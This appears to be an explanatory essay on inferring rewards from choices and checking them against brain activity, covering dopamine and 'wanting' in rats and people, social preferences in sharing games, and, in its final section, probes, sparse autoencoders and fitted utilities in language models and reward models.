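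Electrical stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus, a region involved in feeding, can make rats eat avidly, yet they show, if anything, more signs of disgust at the taste than before. Because the current affects many pathways, this result is weaker evidence about dopamine than about whether animals can eat food without enjoying it.

### A repulsive cue that becomes attractive

In the usual learning models, a cue's value changes only when the animal experiences the cue's outcome again. Mike Robinson and Berridge tested this in 12 rats in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013). Whenever one metal lever slid into the cage, a solution about three times as salty as seawater flowed into the rat's mouth. A second lever was followed by sugar water, and a third by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed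 themselves against the opposite wall.

The researchers then injected drugs that produce a strong appetite for salt, a state the rats had never been in. The next day they presented the levers without any liquid. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, sniffed it, nibbled it and pressed it more than ten times as often as on any earlier day. Their behavior toward the other two levers did not change. When the rats' salt levels returned to normal, the salt lever lost much of its attraction.

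A stored value can't explain this, because the rats hadn't tasted salt since they began to crave it. If they had been relying on a stored value, the lever should have stayed repulsive until they tasted salt again and liked it.

Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, add the state of the body to the calculation. They compute "wanting" when the animal meets a cue as

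Ṽ(s) = r̃(r, κ) + γV(s′)

where r is the learned value of the reward paired with the cue and κ (kappa) represents the relevant appetite. If the body is in the same state as during training, κ is 1 and the learned value applies unchanged. In most situations κ multiplies the learned value, so r̃ = κr. If hunger raises κ to 3, a food cue with a learned value of 1 pulls three times as hard.

Multiplication fails for the salt lever because multiplying a negative value by a larger positive number makes it more negative. A negative multiplier would reverse the sign, but it would also make the most disgusting of several salt solutions the most attractive. For reversals, Zhang and colleagues therefore add the logarithm of κ, giving r̃ = r + log κ. The table compares the two rules using made-up values and assumes that nothing further follows the reward.

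| Lever | Learned value r | κ | κr | r + log κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt | −1.3 | 5 | −6.5 | 0.3 |
| Sugar | 1.3 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With a learned value of −1.3, the salt lever becomes attractive once κ exceeds 3.7. An earlier experiment used tones as cues. Once the rats needed salt, neurons in the ventral pallidum, which receives output from the nucleus accumbens, fired at least as much to the salt tone as to the sugar tone. If their firing follows "wanting", κ would have to be about 13.

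The model doesn't specify in advance whether κ multiplies or adds, so the calculation describes the reversal more than it explains it. It does predict that the change happens at once and affects only cues for what the body needs, which is what happened. Planning could also produce this change, if the rat remembered that the lever signals a salty taste and worked out how good that taste would be in its present state. Robinson and Berridge accept that the rats needed a memory of the taste, but distinguish it from a memory of how good the taste had been. Either way, an IRL model whose states include the body's salt level can explain both the avoidance and the approach with one constant reward function.

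The salt experiment separates "wanting" from stored value but not from "liking". More than 80 percent of the rats also licked their paws or stuck out their tongues at the salt lever, and when they later tasted the salt, they reacted as if it were pleasant. Dopamine recordings have the same limitation. According to *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, the activity of rats' dopamine neurons normally fell below baseline when the rats tasted salt, but when the rats were short of salt, the neurons responded to it even more strongly than to sugar. The salt had become both more wanted and more liked, so the recordings could reflect either "wanting" or "liking".

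A sequence of two cues separates them better. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats learned that one cue predicted a second, which predicted sugar. If the sugar is worth 1 and γ is 0.9, the model gives the first cue γr = 0.9 and the second κr = κ. A drug that raises κ from 1 to 2 should double the pull of the second cue but not change that of the first. Amphetamine, and lasting changes from earlier repeated doses of it, mainly increased the firing of ventral pallidum neurons to the second cue, not to the first cue or the sugar.

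Attraction can also grow while the outcome stays bad. In *Wanting what hurts*, researchers used light to stimulate neurons in rats' amygdalas when the rats got electric shocks from a metal rod. The rats repeatedly climbed over a protective barrier to reach the rod and sought out sounds and smells associated with the shocks. The paper suggests that they wanted the rod rather than the shocks, which may have hurt as much as ever. An IRL model that described the behavior only as "touches the rod, gets a shock" would assign that outcome a positive reward.

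### Dopamine and pleasure in people

Addiction is the best-known human case. Incentive-sensitization theory holds that repeated drug use makes the dopamine system more sensitive, which increases the pull of drugs and drug cues, so people may crave a drug that they no longer much enjoy. If dopamine produced pleasure, this sensitization should make addicts enjoy each dose more and need less of it. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2025) notes that nobody thinks this describes addiction.

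Doctors see something similar in patients with Parkinson's disease, who take drugs that raise or imitate dopamine. In a survey of 3,090 patients by Daniel Weintraub and colleagues (2010), 17 percent of those on dopamine agonists, which imitate dopamine, had a problem such as compulsive gambling, shopping or eating, compared with 7 percent of the others. The doctors had not assigned the drugs at random, so other differences between patients could explain part of the gap. Andrew Evans and colleagues (2006) studied patients who took far more of their medication than they needed. Patients in whom a dose released more dopamine in the ventral striatum said they wanted the drug more, but did not say they liked it more.

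*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) reports similar results in other groups. Blocking dopamine receptors, or lowering dopamine through diet, reduced people's desire for more food, cocaine or heroin but not their ratings of how pleasant these were. The review argues, however, that "wanting" normally follows how rewarding something is, and that the two diverge mostly when drugs, electrodes or illness disturb the dopamine system. If so, decision utility may be a fair guide to experienced utility in healthy choosers, though the people who preferred more cold water had no such disturbance.

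#### Happiness after better and worse surprises

Other evidence connects dopamine more closely to how people feel. Robb Rutledge and colleagues, who also tested the prediction-error axioms in the nucleus accumbens, asked people in 2014 to choose between sure amounts of money and gambles, and to rate their happiness every few choices. They modeled the ratings as

happiness = w₀ + w₁ × sure rewards + w₂ × expected winnings + w₃ × prediction errors

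where each term adds up past trials and gives recent ones more weight. Happiness depended less on how much people had won than on whether they were doing better than expected. The same pattern appeared in 26 people in a scanner and in more than 18,000 who played the game on their phones.

In a second experiment, published in 2015, people who took levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, gambled more often when they could win but not when they could only lose. They were also happier after some rewards. By contrast, Liggins, Pihl and colleagues (*The Dopamine Augmenter L-DOPA Does Not Affect Positive Mood*, 2012) gave healthy volunteers two different doses of levodopa and found no change in positive mood. The results are compatible if dopamine affects how people feel about a particular win but not their general mood.

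Levodopa may also act on predicted utility. *Dopamine Enhances Expectation of Pleasure in Humans* reports that people who imagined future events after taking it expected to enjoy them more. A person might then choose an event because they overestimate how much they will enjoy it, without any change in how the event actually feels.

Suppose that momentary happiness really did follow dopamine, and that dopamine signaled prediction errors. Dopamine would still be a poor measure of how well someone's life was going. If we add up the errors over an episode, with no discounting and nothing left to expect at the end, the values of the intermediate states cancel, leaving

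sum of errors = sum of rewards − V(s₀)

where V(s₀) is the total that the person expected at the start. Someone who expects 10 and gets 10 has errors that sum to 0. Someone who expects 2 and gets 6 has errors that sum to 4. The second person had more pleasant surprises and less reward. An inferred reward could predict every dopamine response in both people, yet rank the first as better off while their happiness ratings might favor the second.

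#### Music

The clearest challenge to the separation of "wanting" from "liking" comes from music. In *Dopamine modulates the reward experiences elicited by music*, Ferreri, Mas-Herrero and colleagues (2019) ran a double-blind study in which the same people took the dopamine precursor levodopa and, separately, risperidone, which blocks dopamine receptors. According to Medical Xpress' *Study shows dopamine plays a role in musical pleasure* (2019), people on risperidone enjoyed the music less and offered less money for it, while those on levodopa were more willing to buy it and offered more. Pleasure and willingness to pay changed together, whereas the animal experiments would predict a change only in willingness to pay.

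Risperidone also blocks serotonin receptors, so its effect is weaker evidence about dopamine than levodopa's. PsyPost's *Listening to the music you love will make your brain release more* quotes Ferreri's caution that the results do not show that taking dopamine will make music more enjoyable. A research summary from ICREA, a Catalan research institution, suggests that dopamine may play a different or additional role in abstract pleasures such as music. One reason could be that much of the pleasure of music comes from anticipating what comes next, so "wanting" the next phrase is part of enjoying the song. A listener has no separate moment of consumption, unlike a rat that anticipates sugar and then tastes it.

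Chemicals other than dopamine probably also contribute to pleasure. *Music engages the phasic dopaminergic D1-receptor system in humans*, a brain-imaging paper, cites recent evidence that opioid receptors play a prominent part in the response to pleasurable music. In rats, injecting morphine into the nucleus accumbens increases the facial signs of "liking", but raising dopamine does not.

### Whose choices should count

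For most of the experiments in this section, a perfect match between dopamine and an inferred reward would be good evidence about what drives choice but poor evidence about what is good for the chooser. Finding that monkeys' dopamine follows a utility prediction error doesn't show that the monkeys enjoy the juice in proportion to its utility. In an addict, the match could be perfect because the drug has changed both the dopamine signal and the choices.

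In 2009, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel published a way to judge welfare from people's choices without accepting every choice. Their rule counts x as better than y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. For example, a smoker might turn down cigarettes when calm but accept one whenever a colleague lights up. These choices conflict, so the rule ranks neither option above the other. But if evidence from psychology or neuroscience shows that the smoker's decision process malfunctions when the colleague lights up, an analyst can discard the choices made then. Applied to the remaining choices, the rule ranks not smoking as better.

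In earlier work on addiction, Bernheim and Rangel argued that drug cues can make the dopamine system overestimate how good a drug will be. They compared such choices with the mistakes of American visitors to Britain who look left before crossing and step in front of cars coming from the right. Stepping into the road doesn't show that the visitors wanted to be hit.

We can't tell from a brain recording whether "wanting" is misfiring unless we already know what is good for the animal. In the model by Zhang and colleagues, salt deprivation and amphetamine both act by raising κ, but salt deprivation makes a rat seek what its body needs, while amphetamine makes it chase sugar harder for no benefit. An analyst who saw only the jump in "wanting" could not tell the two apart. Trusting calm choices over heated ones doesn't help either, because the rat that had enough salt avoided the lever and the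 rat in a sudden craving was right to approach it.

One answer is to make experienced utility the standard. *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation* (Kahneman and Sugden, 2005) explores this for public policy, partly because people are bad at predicting their own feelings. They overrate the importance of whatever they are thinking about and underestimate how much they will get used to new circumstances. But people also want things other than pleasant feelings, and Kahneman and colleagues say their analysis applies only where a separate value judgment has made experience the relevant criterion. Gul and Pesendorfer, who consider brain data irrelevant to economics, object more broadly to economists acting as therapists who correct people's goals.

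Factual mistakes are the easiest cases. The patient with amnesia would stop using the faulty toaster if someone told him about the shocks. People who compare the two cold-water trials on paper almost always pick the shorter one, so we can use their own judgment to overrule the choice they made from memory. Addiction is harder because, as Zhang and colleagues note, addicts may know that the drug will not be very pleasant, think it not worth taking and still take it. Telling them the facts doesn't change their choice, so someone has to decide whether the craving or the judgment should count.

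## Social preferences inferred from money-sharing games

In the experiments described so far, the rewards went to the person choosing. People also give money to strangers, and economists use such choices, mostly in two games, to estimate how much people care about others. In the *dictator game*, one player receives some money and decides how much to give to a second player, who has no say. In the *ultimatum game*, the second player can refuse the offer, in which case neither player gets anything.

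In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a utility function for such games, based on the idea that people dislike unequal payoffs:

U = own payoff − α × (amount behind) − β × (amount ahead)

At most one of the two penalties applies, since no one can be both ahead and behind. Researchers commonly use the ultimatum game to measure α and the dictator game to measure β, according to *Neuronal Circuits for Social Decision-Making and Their Clinical Implications*. For instance, a responder who refuses 2 dollars out of 10 but accepts 3 must have an α between 0.33 and 0.75.

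### Estimating β from one person's choices

An ordinary dictator game reveals little about β. Each dollar given away costs the dictator 1 dollar and shrinks the lead by 2, so the formula predicts that people give half if β is above 0.5 and nothing if it is below. Choices between fixed splits are more informative. Suppose a woman can keep 10 dollars and leave the other player nothing, which is worth 10 − 10β to her. If she gives this up for a split of 7 dollars each but not for 6 each, then 10 − 10β lies between 6 and 7, so β is between 0.3 and 0.4. This means that each dollar she is ahead bothers her as much as losing 30 to 40 cents.

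Other motives explain the same two choices equally well.

| Motive | Utility | What her choices imply |
|---|---|---|
| Dislike of being ahead | own − β × lead | β between 0.3 and 0.4 |
| Care for the other player | own + w × other's payoff | w between 0.43 and 0.67 |
| Reputation | own + h for an equal split | h between 3 and 4 dollars |

She may also be selfish and careless. Under the noisy choice rule from the corridor example, with a noise level of 3 dollars, a person who cares only about her own money still picks 7 dollars each over 10 dollars for herself 27 percent of the time.

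Better experiments can separate some of these motives. Suppose a player can either take 7 dollars and give the other player 7, or take 7 and give the other player 10. Dislike of inequality favors the equal split, and care for the other player favors giving 10. Keeping her choices private should weaken her concern for reputation, and repeating the choices shows how erratic they are. Several groups have looked for further evidence in the brain.

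### Watching someone else get money

Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues (2010) used ratings instead of choices. They paid 20 pairs of men $30 each, then gave one randomly picked man in each pair a $50 bonus. In the scanner, the men rated how appealing they found possible payments to themselves or to the other man. They could not affect the payments, so they had nothing to gain from looking generous.

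The Fehr-Schmidt formula predicts that, for the richer man, a dollar for himself adds 1 − β to his utility, and a dollar for the other man adds β because it reduces his lead. For the poorer man, a dollar for himself adds 1 + α, and a dollar for the other man subtracts α.

In the richer men, the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex responded more to money for the other man than to money for themselves. If the BOLD signal follows utility, their β must be above 0.5. Neuroskeptic points out in *Is Your Brain A Communist?* that their ratings were less egalitarian than that. The poorer men disliked seeing the richer man get more, which implies a positive α, but Colin Camerer, one of the researchers, said in a Caltech news release that their brains showed "essentially no reaction" to it. The brain signals therefore suggest that people strongly dislike being ahead and hardly mind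 being behind, but behavior in games suggests otherwise. Holper, Burke and colleagues (2018) found in *Inequality signals in dorsolateral prefrontal cortex inform social preference models* that all their participants disliked being behind but differed a lot in how they felt about being ahead.

The richer men had just won 50 dollars, so more money may have excited them less. This could explain their weak response to their own gains but not their response to the other man's. Camerer suggested that seeing the other man get money relieved their guilt.

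### Taxes and donations

Harbaugh, Mayr and Burghart (2007), in *Neural Responses to Taxation and Voluntary Giving Reveal Motives for Charitable Donations*, connected brain signals to what people gave. They gave 19 women $100 each and scanned them during transfers to a local food bank. Half the transfers were compulsory, like a tax, and the women could accept or reject the others. The women knew the experimenters would not see their choices.

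Economists distinguish two motives for donating. A *pure altruist* wants the food bank to have more money, wherever it comes from, while someone who gives for the *warm glow* enjoys the act of giving. Only a pure altruist should like a tax that funds the food bank. In the compulsory trials, activity in the ventral striatum rose with money for the food bank and with money for the woman herself.

Harbaugh and colleagues then used these responses to predict voluntary giving. The ten women who had responded more to the food bank's gains than to their own accepted 58 percent of the costly voluntary transfers, while the other nine accepted 31 percent (p = 0.015). This is better evidence than an average response to giving, because brain signals measured on trials without a choice predicted choices on other trials. General excitement could explain this result only if it differed between women in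 the same way as their generosity. But with 19 women, the size of the difference is very uncertain.

The evidence for a warm glow is weaker. Activity in the caudate and the right nucleus accumbens was higher when transfers were voluntary, even after the researchers adjusted for the money that women saved by rejecting some transfers. But the voluntary trials included refusals, so the comparison shows an effect of having a choice. Earlier studies had found that these areas respond more to rewards that depend on a person's own actions. Either a warm glow from giving or a general effect of being in control would produce this result.

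### Separating fairness from efficiency

In these experiments, the person's own money was always at stake or at least in view. Hsu, Anen and Quartz (2008), in *The Right and the Good*, removed it by asking 26 people to decide which children in a Ugandan orphanage would lose donated meals. Each of 18 trials showed three children with 24 meals each. The participant could take meals from one child, or take a larger total from the other two. The researchers modeled the choices with

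U = M − θG

where M is the total number of meals left, G is the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality between 0 and 1, and θ is the weight a person puts on inequality.

In one trial, people chose between taking 23 meals from one child and taking 13 from each of two others. Sharing the loss takes three more meals in total but lowers the Gini coefficient of the losses from 0.67 to 0.33, so a person should choose it if θ is above 9. The estimated θ for the whole group was about 7, and 46 percent of people shared the loss. When the two children would lose 21 and 5 meals instead of 13 each, a person should share the loss only if θ is above about 23, and 38 percent did.

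*Justice in the brain*, from the University of Illinois, reports that activity in the putamen followed the number of meals, activity in the insula (a fold of cortex involved in sensing the state of the body) followed inequality, and activity in the caudate combined the two. Among the 24 people with usable scans, the insula and caudate signals also varied with people's θ, with rank correlations of about 0.4, but the putamen signal did not vary reliably with it. The model predicts this difference because θ affects only the weight of inequality. The correlations are modest, but they link separate terms of the inferred utility function to separate signals, which a single correlation with overall utility could not do.

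### Does striatal activity show that giving is rewarding?

Fehr and Camerer (2007), in *Social neuroeconomics*, argue that it is useful to interpret social preferences as if people gave or cooperated because they found it rewarding. They note that activity in reward-related areas consistently accompanies such behavior. But using this activity to conclude that people find giving rewarding is a *reverse inference*, an inference from brain activity to a mental state. Such an inference is reliable only if the activity rarely occurs without that state.

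Neuroskeptic makes this objection to the study by Tricomi and colleagues, noting that our pupils dilate when we see someone attractive but would also dilate if we met a lion. Likewise, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex responds to money, but there is evidence that it also responds to angry and sad faces. The psychologist Russell Poldrack, whom Neuroskeptic quotes, recommended in 2006 that researchers use reverse inference mainly to suggest hypotheses for further experiments.

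Two other studies show how flexible the inference can be. Güroğlu, Will and Crone (2014), in *Neural Correlates of Advantageous and Disadvantageous Inequity in Sharing Decisions*, found activity in the ventral striatum and ventromedial prefrontal cortex when people chose an unequal split that favored the other person. If this activity means reward, these people liked getting less than the other person, contrary to the Fehr-Schmidt formula. In *Functional Connectivity Basis and Underlying Cognitive Mechanisms for Gender Differences*, activity in women's ventral striatum rose as inequality increased. On the same reading, the women enjoyed inequality, yet the researchers concluded that the region is important in aversion to it. If both a rise and a fall in activity can count as evidence that people like equality, the activity can't be used to test whether they do.

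The insula raises the same problem. Hsu took its activity as a sign that emotion plays a role in judgments of fairness. But the insula also responds to hunger, drug cravings, anger, fear, disgust and happiness, so we cannot tell from its activity which emotion a person felt, if any.

#### Monkeys that pay to look

A trade-off is better evidence than neural activity alone. As Padoa-Schioppa and Cai recount, Watson and Platt let male monkeys choose between juice alone and a different amount of juice with a picture of another monkey. They gave up juice to see females' hindquarters. If a monkey is indifferent between 0.20 ml of juice alone and 0.17 ml with the picture, the picture is worth 0.03 ml of juice to him. The firing of OFC neurons followed values calculated this way, which would not have happened if the cells responded only to juice or only to the picture.

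Even so, the value inferred from a monkey's choices does not show that it *enjoys* the picture. Monkeys also choose to see the faces of other males, though Klein and Platt found that they look at these for less time than at female hindquarters, and suggest that they choose male faces because these predict a threat. A monkey may therefore choose a picture because it is useful to know what a rival is doing. The OFC signal would match the picture's inferred value whether the monkey enjoyed the picture or found it useful.

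### When generosity is a mistake

Suppose a man makes 100 choices between a generous and a selfish option, and he prefers the selfish one in 90 of them. If he picks the wrong option by mistake 10 percent of the time, he makes 9 generous choices by mistake and 9 on purpose. Half of his generous choices are therefore mistakes, compared with only 1 of his 82 selfish choices. Counting his generous choices would overstate his generosity, because he makes 18 of them but prefers the generous option only 10 times.

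Hutcherson, Bushong and Rangel (2015), in *A Neurocomputational Model of Altruistic Choice and Its Implications*, argue that many real donations are of this kind. In their experiment, 51 men each made 180 choices about money for themselves and an anonymous partner. Each choice was between 50 dollars for each person and a proposal that gave one of them more and the other less. The men chose generously 21 percent of the time on average, though some never did and one did so 61 percent of the time.

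The researchers fitted a *drift-diffusion model*, in which evidence about the proposal builds up until it reaches a barrier for "yes" or "no". At each moment, the total X changes by

w_self × (own payoff − 50) + w_other × (partner's payoff − 50) + noise

The average weights were 0.006 for the participant's own money and 0.001 for the partner's, so a dollar for the partner counted about a sixth as much as a dollar for oneself. If the proposal is 40 dollars for the participant and 80 for the partner, X changes by 0.006 × (−10) + 0.001 × 30 = −0.03 at each step without noise, so a man with average weights should reject it. If noise pushes X to the "yes" barrier first, he accepts by mistake and gives up 10 dollars.

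In the Fehr-Schmidt formula, a person who is ahead has a utility of (1 − β) × own + β × other, so weighting one's own money six times as heavily as the other person's means a β of about 0.14. The model fitted choices better when its parameters could vary with who was ahead. Men who would end up behind gave more weight to their own money and less to their partner's, as Fehr and Schmidt's formula predicts.

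Hutcherson and colleagues used each man's fitted weights to estimate that 49 percent of generous choices were errors, compared with 10 percent of selfish ones. Men with lower barriers, who needed less evidence to decide, also gave more. Time pressure or distraction could therefore make people more generous without changing what they want.

#### Slower choices and stronger signals

Generous choices took longer than selfish ones (2.30 seconds against 2.13) and were accompanied by more activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the temporoparietal junction, a region toward the back of the brain involved in thinking about other people. Earlier researchers had interpreted the greater ventromedial prefrontal activity as a sign that giving is rewarding, and the greater temporoparietal activity as a sign that it takes self-control. The model offers a simpler explanation for both: slower decisions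 involve more accumulation of evidence, which produces a larger BOLD signal. When Hutcherson and colleagues controlled for the amount of accumulation the model predicted, neither difference in activity was detectable.

Brain activity rose with the partner's payoff in the temporoparietal junction, with the man's own payoff in the ventral striatum, and with both in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. The model still includes a preference for giving, but a much smaller one than you would infer from the number of donations.

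#### A test for relief

Calling a choice a mistake means assuming that the weights stay constant. A man who decides on principle to be generous every fifth time would look like a selfish man who errs. To find out whether the men regretted their generosity, the researchers had a computer reverse 40 percent of the men's choices at random. A man should be relieved by the reversal if he had given by mistake and disappointed if he had meant to give.

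The response of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex to a reversal, compared with its response when the choice went through, was higher after generous choices than after selfish ones (p = 0.02). This difference was larger in men whose generous choices were more likely to be errors according to the model (correlation 0.43). The analysis controlled for the amounts of money each person received.

Men might welcome the reversal of a generous choice for a reason other than relief over a mistake. They keep the money and can still think of themselves as generous, and their partners know that the computer may be to blame. This outcome is better for more selfish men, who also have the highest predicted error rates. The test relies on reverse inference, because it takes activity in this region as a sign that a man welcomed the outcome. A more direct test would be to show people their generous choices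 again and let them change their minds.

### Drugs that change sharing

Kishida and Montague note in *Imaging Models of Valuation During Social Interaction in Humans* that studies of social exchange use a learning model to connect the BOLD signal to dopamine. Drugs provide a more direct test. In the double-blind study *Dopamine Modulates Egalitarian Behavior in Humans*, Sáez, Zhu and colleagues (2015) gave 35 people tolcapone, which slows the breakdown of dopamine, on one day and a placebo on another.

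The participants played a dictator game with tokens whose value depended on who ended up with them. Suppose a player has 40 tokens, each worth 1 dollar if kept and 3 if given away. A player who wants equality gives 10, so that both get 30 dollars. A player who doesn't mind inequality and values the other's dollars at more than a third of their own gives all 40. The game can therefore distinguish dislike of inequality from concern for the other player's payoff, which ordinary dictator games cannot.

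Tolcapone did not significantly change the amount people gave (48 dollars on placebo and 46 on the drug), but it reduced the average gap between the players by 8 percent, from 87 to 80 dollars. In the notation used here, β rose from 0.39 to 0.49 and α from 0.20 to 0.37, although the confidence intervals for both changes came close to zero. The noise in people's choices stayed about the same, so errors probably did not cause the smaller gap.

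Raising dopamine does not necessarily make people kinder. Sáez and colleagues cite an experiment in which levodopa made people more selfish, and *Enhancement in dopamine reduces generous behaviour in women* (2019) reports an effect in the same direction. These results conflict less with tolcapone's effect than they seem to, because tolcapone made splits more equal without increasing the amount given. The drugs also act differently. Tolcapone raises dopamine mainly in the frontal cortex, where it may strengthen the representation of a social norm, so its effect does not show that equal splits became more rewarding.

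### Stimulating the prefrontal cortex

Ruff, Ugazio and Fehr (2013), in *Changing social norm compliance with noninvasive brain stimulation*, passed a weak current through the scalp to raise or lower activity in the right lateral prefrontal cortex. Live Science's *Zapping the Brain Makes People Obey Social Norms* describes the game, which female students played for real money. One student divided a sum with another, who in some rounds could punish an unfair split. Students gave away 10 to 20 percent on average without the threat of punishment and 40 to 50 percent with it.

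Raising activity made students give more under threat but less when giving was voluntary. Lowering activity had the opposite effects. If the current had changed only β, giving should have moved in the same direction in both conditions. The region seems instead to affect how people respond to the social situation, and stimulation had much weaker effects when students played against a computer. An analyst who inferred preferences from the amount given, but left the threat of punishment out of the model, would conclude that students who gave half had a β of at least 0.5, even though some may only have been protecting their money.

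Effects of this kind are small on average. Across randomized trials in healthy young adults, a single session of current meant to excite the targeted area increased prosocial behavior by about 0.27 standard deviations, but results were inconsistent between trials. *Augmentation of frontoparietal gamma-band phase coupling enhances human altruistic behavior* (February 2026) used alternating current to synchronize fast rhythms in the frontal and parietal cortex, and people made more altruistic choices. The researchers compared three models of how people weigh others' money against their own. One assumes that choices are equally consistent throughout, another lets consistency differ between conditions, and the third adds a concern for the total that both people receive. Stimulation experiments need to check consistency because a mostly selfish person who starts choosing more randomly will also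 give more away.

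## Checking the rewards of AI models against their internal activity

Researchers now make similar comparisons in AI models, where they can record every unit and repeat an experiment exactly. Most of this work is on *language models*, programs that produce text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. For these models, "reward" can mean three things.

| Object | Where it comes from | What researchers know about it |
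|---|---|---|
| Reward model | A separate network that learns from human judgments to score responses | The score of any response, but not the reasons for it |
| Training reward | The number developers use to adjust the language model, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one | The exact rule, if the developers disclose it |
| Inferred utility | A utility function that researchers fit to the language model's choices | Only an estimate |

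Suppose human raters tend to prefer long answers. A reward model trained on their preferences will give long answers higher scores, and a language model trained on those scores will write longer answers. Its choices may then fit a utility function that assigns higher utility to longer answers. But training may only have made long answers more likely, without creating anything inside the model that represents them as better. Animals that learn a policy directly could likewise choose an option consistently without representing it as better.

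### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

Each layer of a language model turns every token into a list of numbers, called *activations*. In Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, the list has 8,192 numbers, and the model has 80 layers. A *probe* is a simple classifier or regression that predicts some quantity from these numbers, for example

estimated utility = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

where the h's are activations and researchers choose the weights w and the constant b to get the best match. A probe is the counterpart of recording, but it has much more freedom than a test of whether one neuron's firing follows value. With 8,192 weights, it can generally fit any 500 utilities exactly, even random ones. A match therefore means something only for outcomes the probe has not seen, and only if the probe does better than one trained on shuffled utilities. These controls guard against chance matches, much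 as comparing sessions guards against neurons whose firing merely drifts.

One activation often helps to represent several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites the list as a sum of *features*,

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where each d is a fixed direction and only a few of the strengths f differ from zero at any moment. Researchers label a feature by looking at the text that activates it. The label is a linking hypothesis, like the name "offer value cell".

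*Steering*, the counterpart of stimulation, adds a multiple of some direction to the activations while the model runs. Researchers can also set a feature to zero, which resembles silencing, or *clamp* it at a fixed value. With these methods, researchers change exactly the direction they choose, whereas a current in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) reaches cells for both juices. But a feature can carry information that later layers barely use. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of preliminary results from the AI company, reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether steering with it will change behavior.

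### What reward models respond to

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes how developers usually build a reward model. They take a language model, replace the part that outputs words with one that outputs a single score, and train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which people preferred. They assume that people choose by the noisy choice rule from the corridor example, with the difference between the two scores as the gap and τ set to 1. Adding 5 to both scores does not change the gap, so the comparisons do not determine how scores for different prompts compare. Rewards inferred from choices have a similar ambiguity.

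Researchers can compute a reward model's score for any response, so they don't have to infer it from behavior. They look inside the model to find out what produces the score. The same paper builds a sparse autoencoder into the reward model, so each score comes from a few readable features. *SAFER* (2025), which applies sparse autoencoders to safety in reward models, notes that earlier studies mostly used these autoencoders on models that generate text.

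*SparseRM* (2025) builds a model of preferences from such features. In one test using questions about common falsehoods, four of the ten most prominent features concerned whether statements are correct. Others responded to joking or to concluding remarks. The paper takes this result as evidence that the model has internal mechanisms for judging statements. But if the false answers contained more jokes, a feature for joking would separate them from the true ones even if it did not track correctness. Researchers could check this by adding jokes to the true answers.

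### Utilities fitted to forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted utility functions to the choices of 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of events, including "You receive a kayak" and one about a 10 percent fall in global poverty. The models saw two descriptions at a time and had to choose the event they would prefer by answering "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked each question ten times and presented the pair in both orders.

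They assumed that the utility of each outcome varies from one answer to the next around a mean μ with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y)/√(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, as in the juice experiments. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 1, the model should choose x 76 percent of the time.

The utilities fitted larger models better. In the largest models, preferences were intransitive in fewer than 1 percent of randomly chosen triples of outcomes. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and four kinds of outcome, and found a similarly close fit. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94 percent of the choices that the researchers had left out of the fitting.

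Mazeika and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict each outcome's utility from the activations it produced in the model. In larger models, these predictions accounted for choices almost as well as utilities fitted directly to the choices, though the researchers show the accuracy only in graphs, without exact numbers. They conclude that the models represent utility internally, and compare this finding with Stauffer and colleagues' dopamine recordings in monkeys.

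This comparison overstates the evidence from probes. Stauffer and colleagues predicted which of three equal amounts of extra juice would produce the strongest response, and the neurons' firing matched the prediction. A probe's weights, by contrast, are fitted to the preferences the probe is supposed to explain. The activations for "You receive $500,000" also carry a lot of information about money, luck and what people usually want, and a probe could use it to predict the model's choices even if nothing in the model computed a utility.

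The probe could plausibly be measuring how good most people would find an outcome, rather than the model's own utility. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to look at outcomes that different models rank differently, and check whether each model's activations predict its own ranking better than another model's. Kable and Glimcher did something similar for people when they compared discount rates. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities become more alike as the models grow, so the test would be hard to run on the largest ones.

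#### Sensitivity to wording and order

Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed highly correlated when they changed the language, punctuation, question wording or option labels, or put the question after a long software task. They compared these correlations with those for random rankings, which is an easy standard to beat.

Other studies found less stability. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), who found that measures of models' cultural values varied greatly with the format and phrasing of the questions. It also cites evidence that reversing the options or negating a statement makes answers less consistent. *Style over Story* (2025), which measures models' preferences among story elements, used several sets of instructions and shuffled its options for this reason.

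Small changes in utility can greatly change the exchange rates that researchers calculate from them. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve U = a ln(N) + b to the utility of saving N lives in each country, and concluded that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. If a is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is e^(gap/a), where the gap is the difference in b. With made-up values of 0.5 for a and 1.15 for the gap, the rate is about 10. If a change in wording raised the gap to 1.5, the rate would double to about 20.

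The order of the options also mattered. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues argue that always giving the same letter expresses indifference. As evidence, they show that averaging over both orders makes the utilities fit better.

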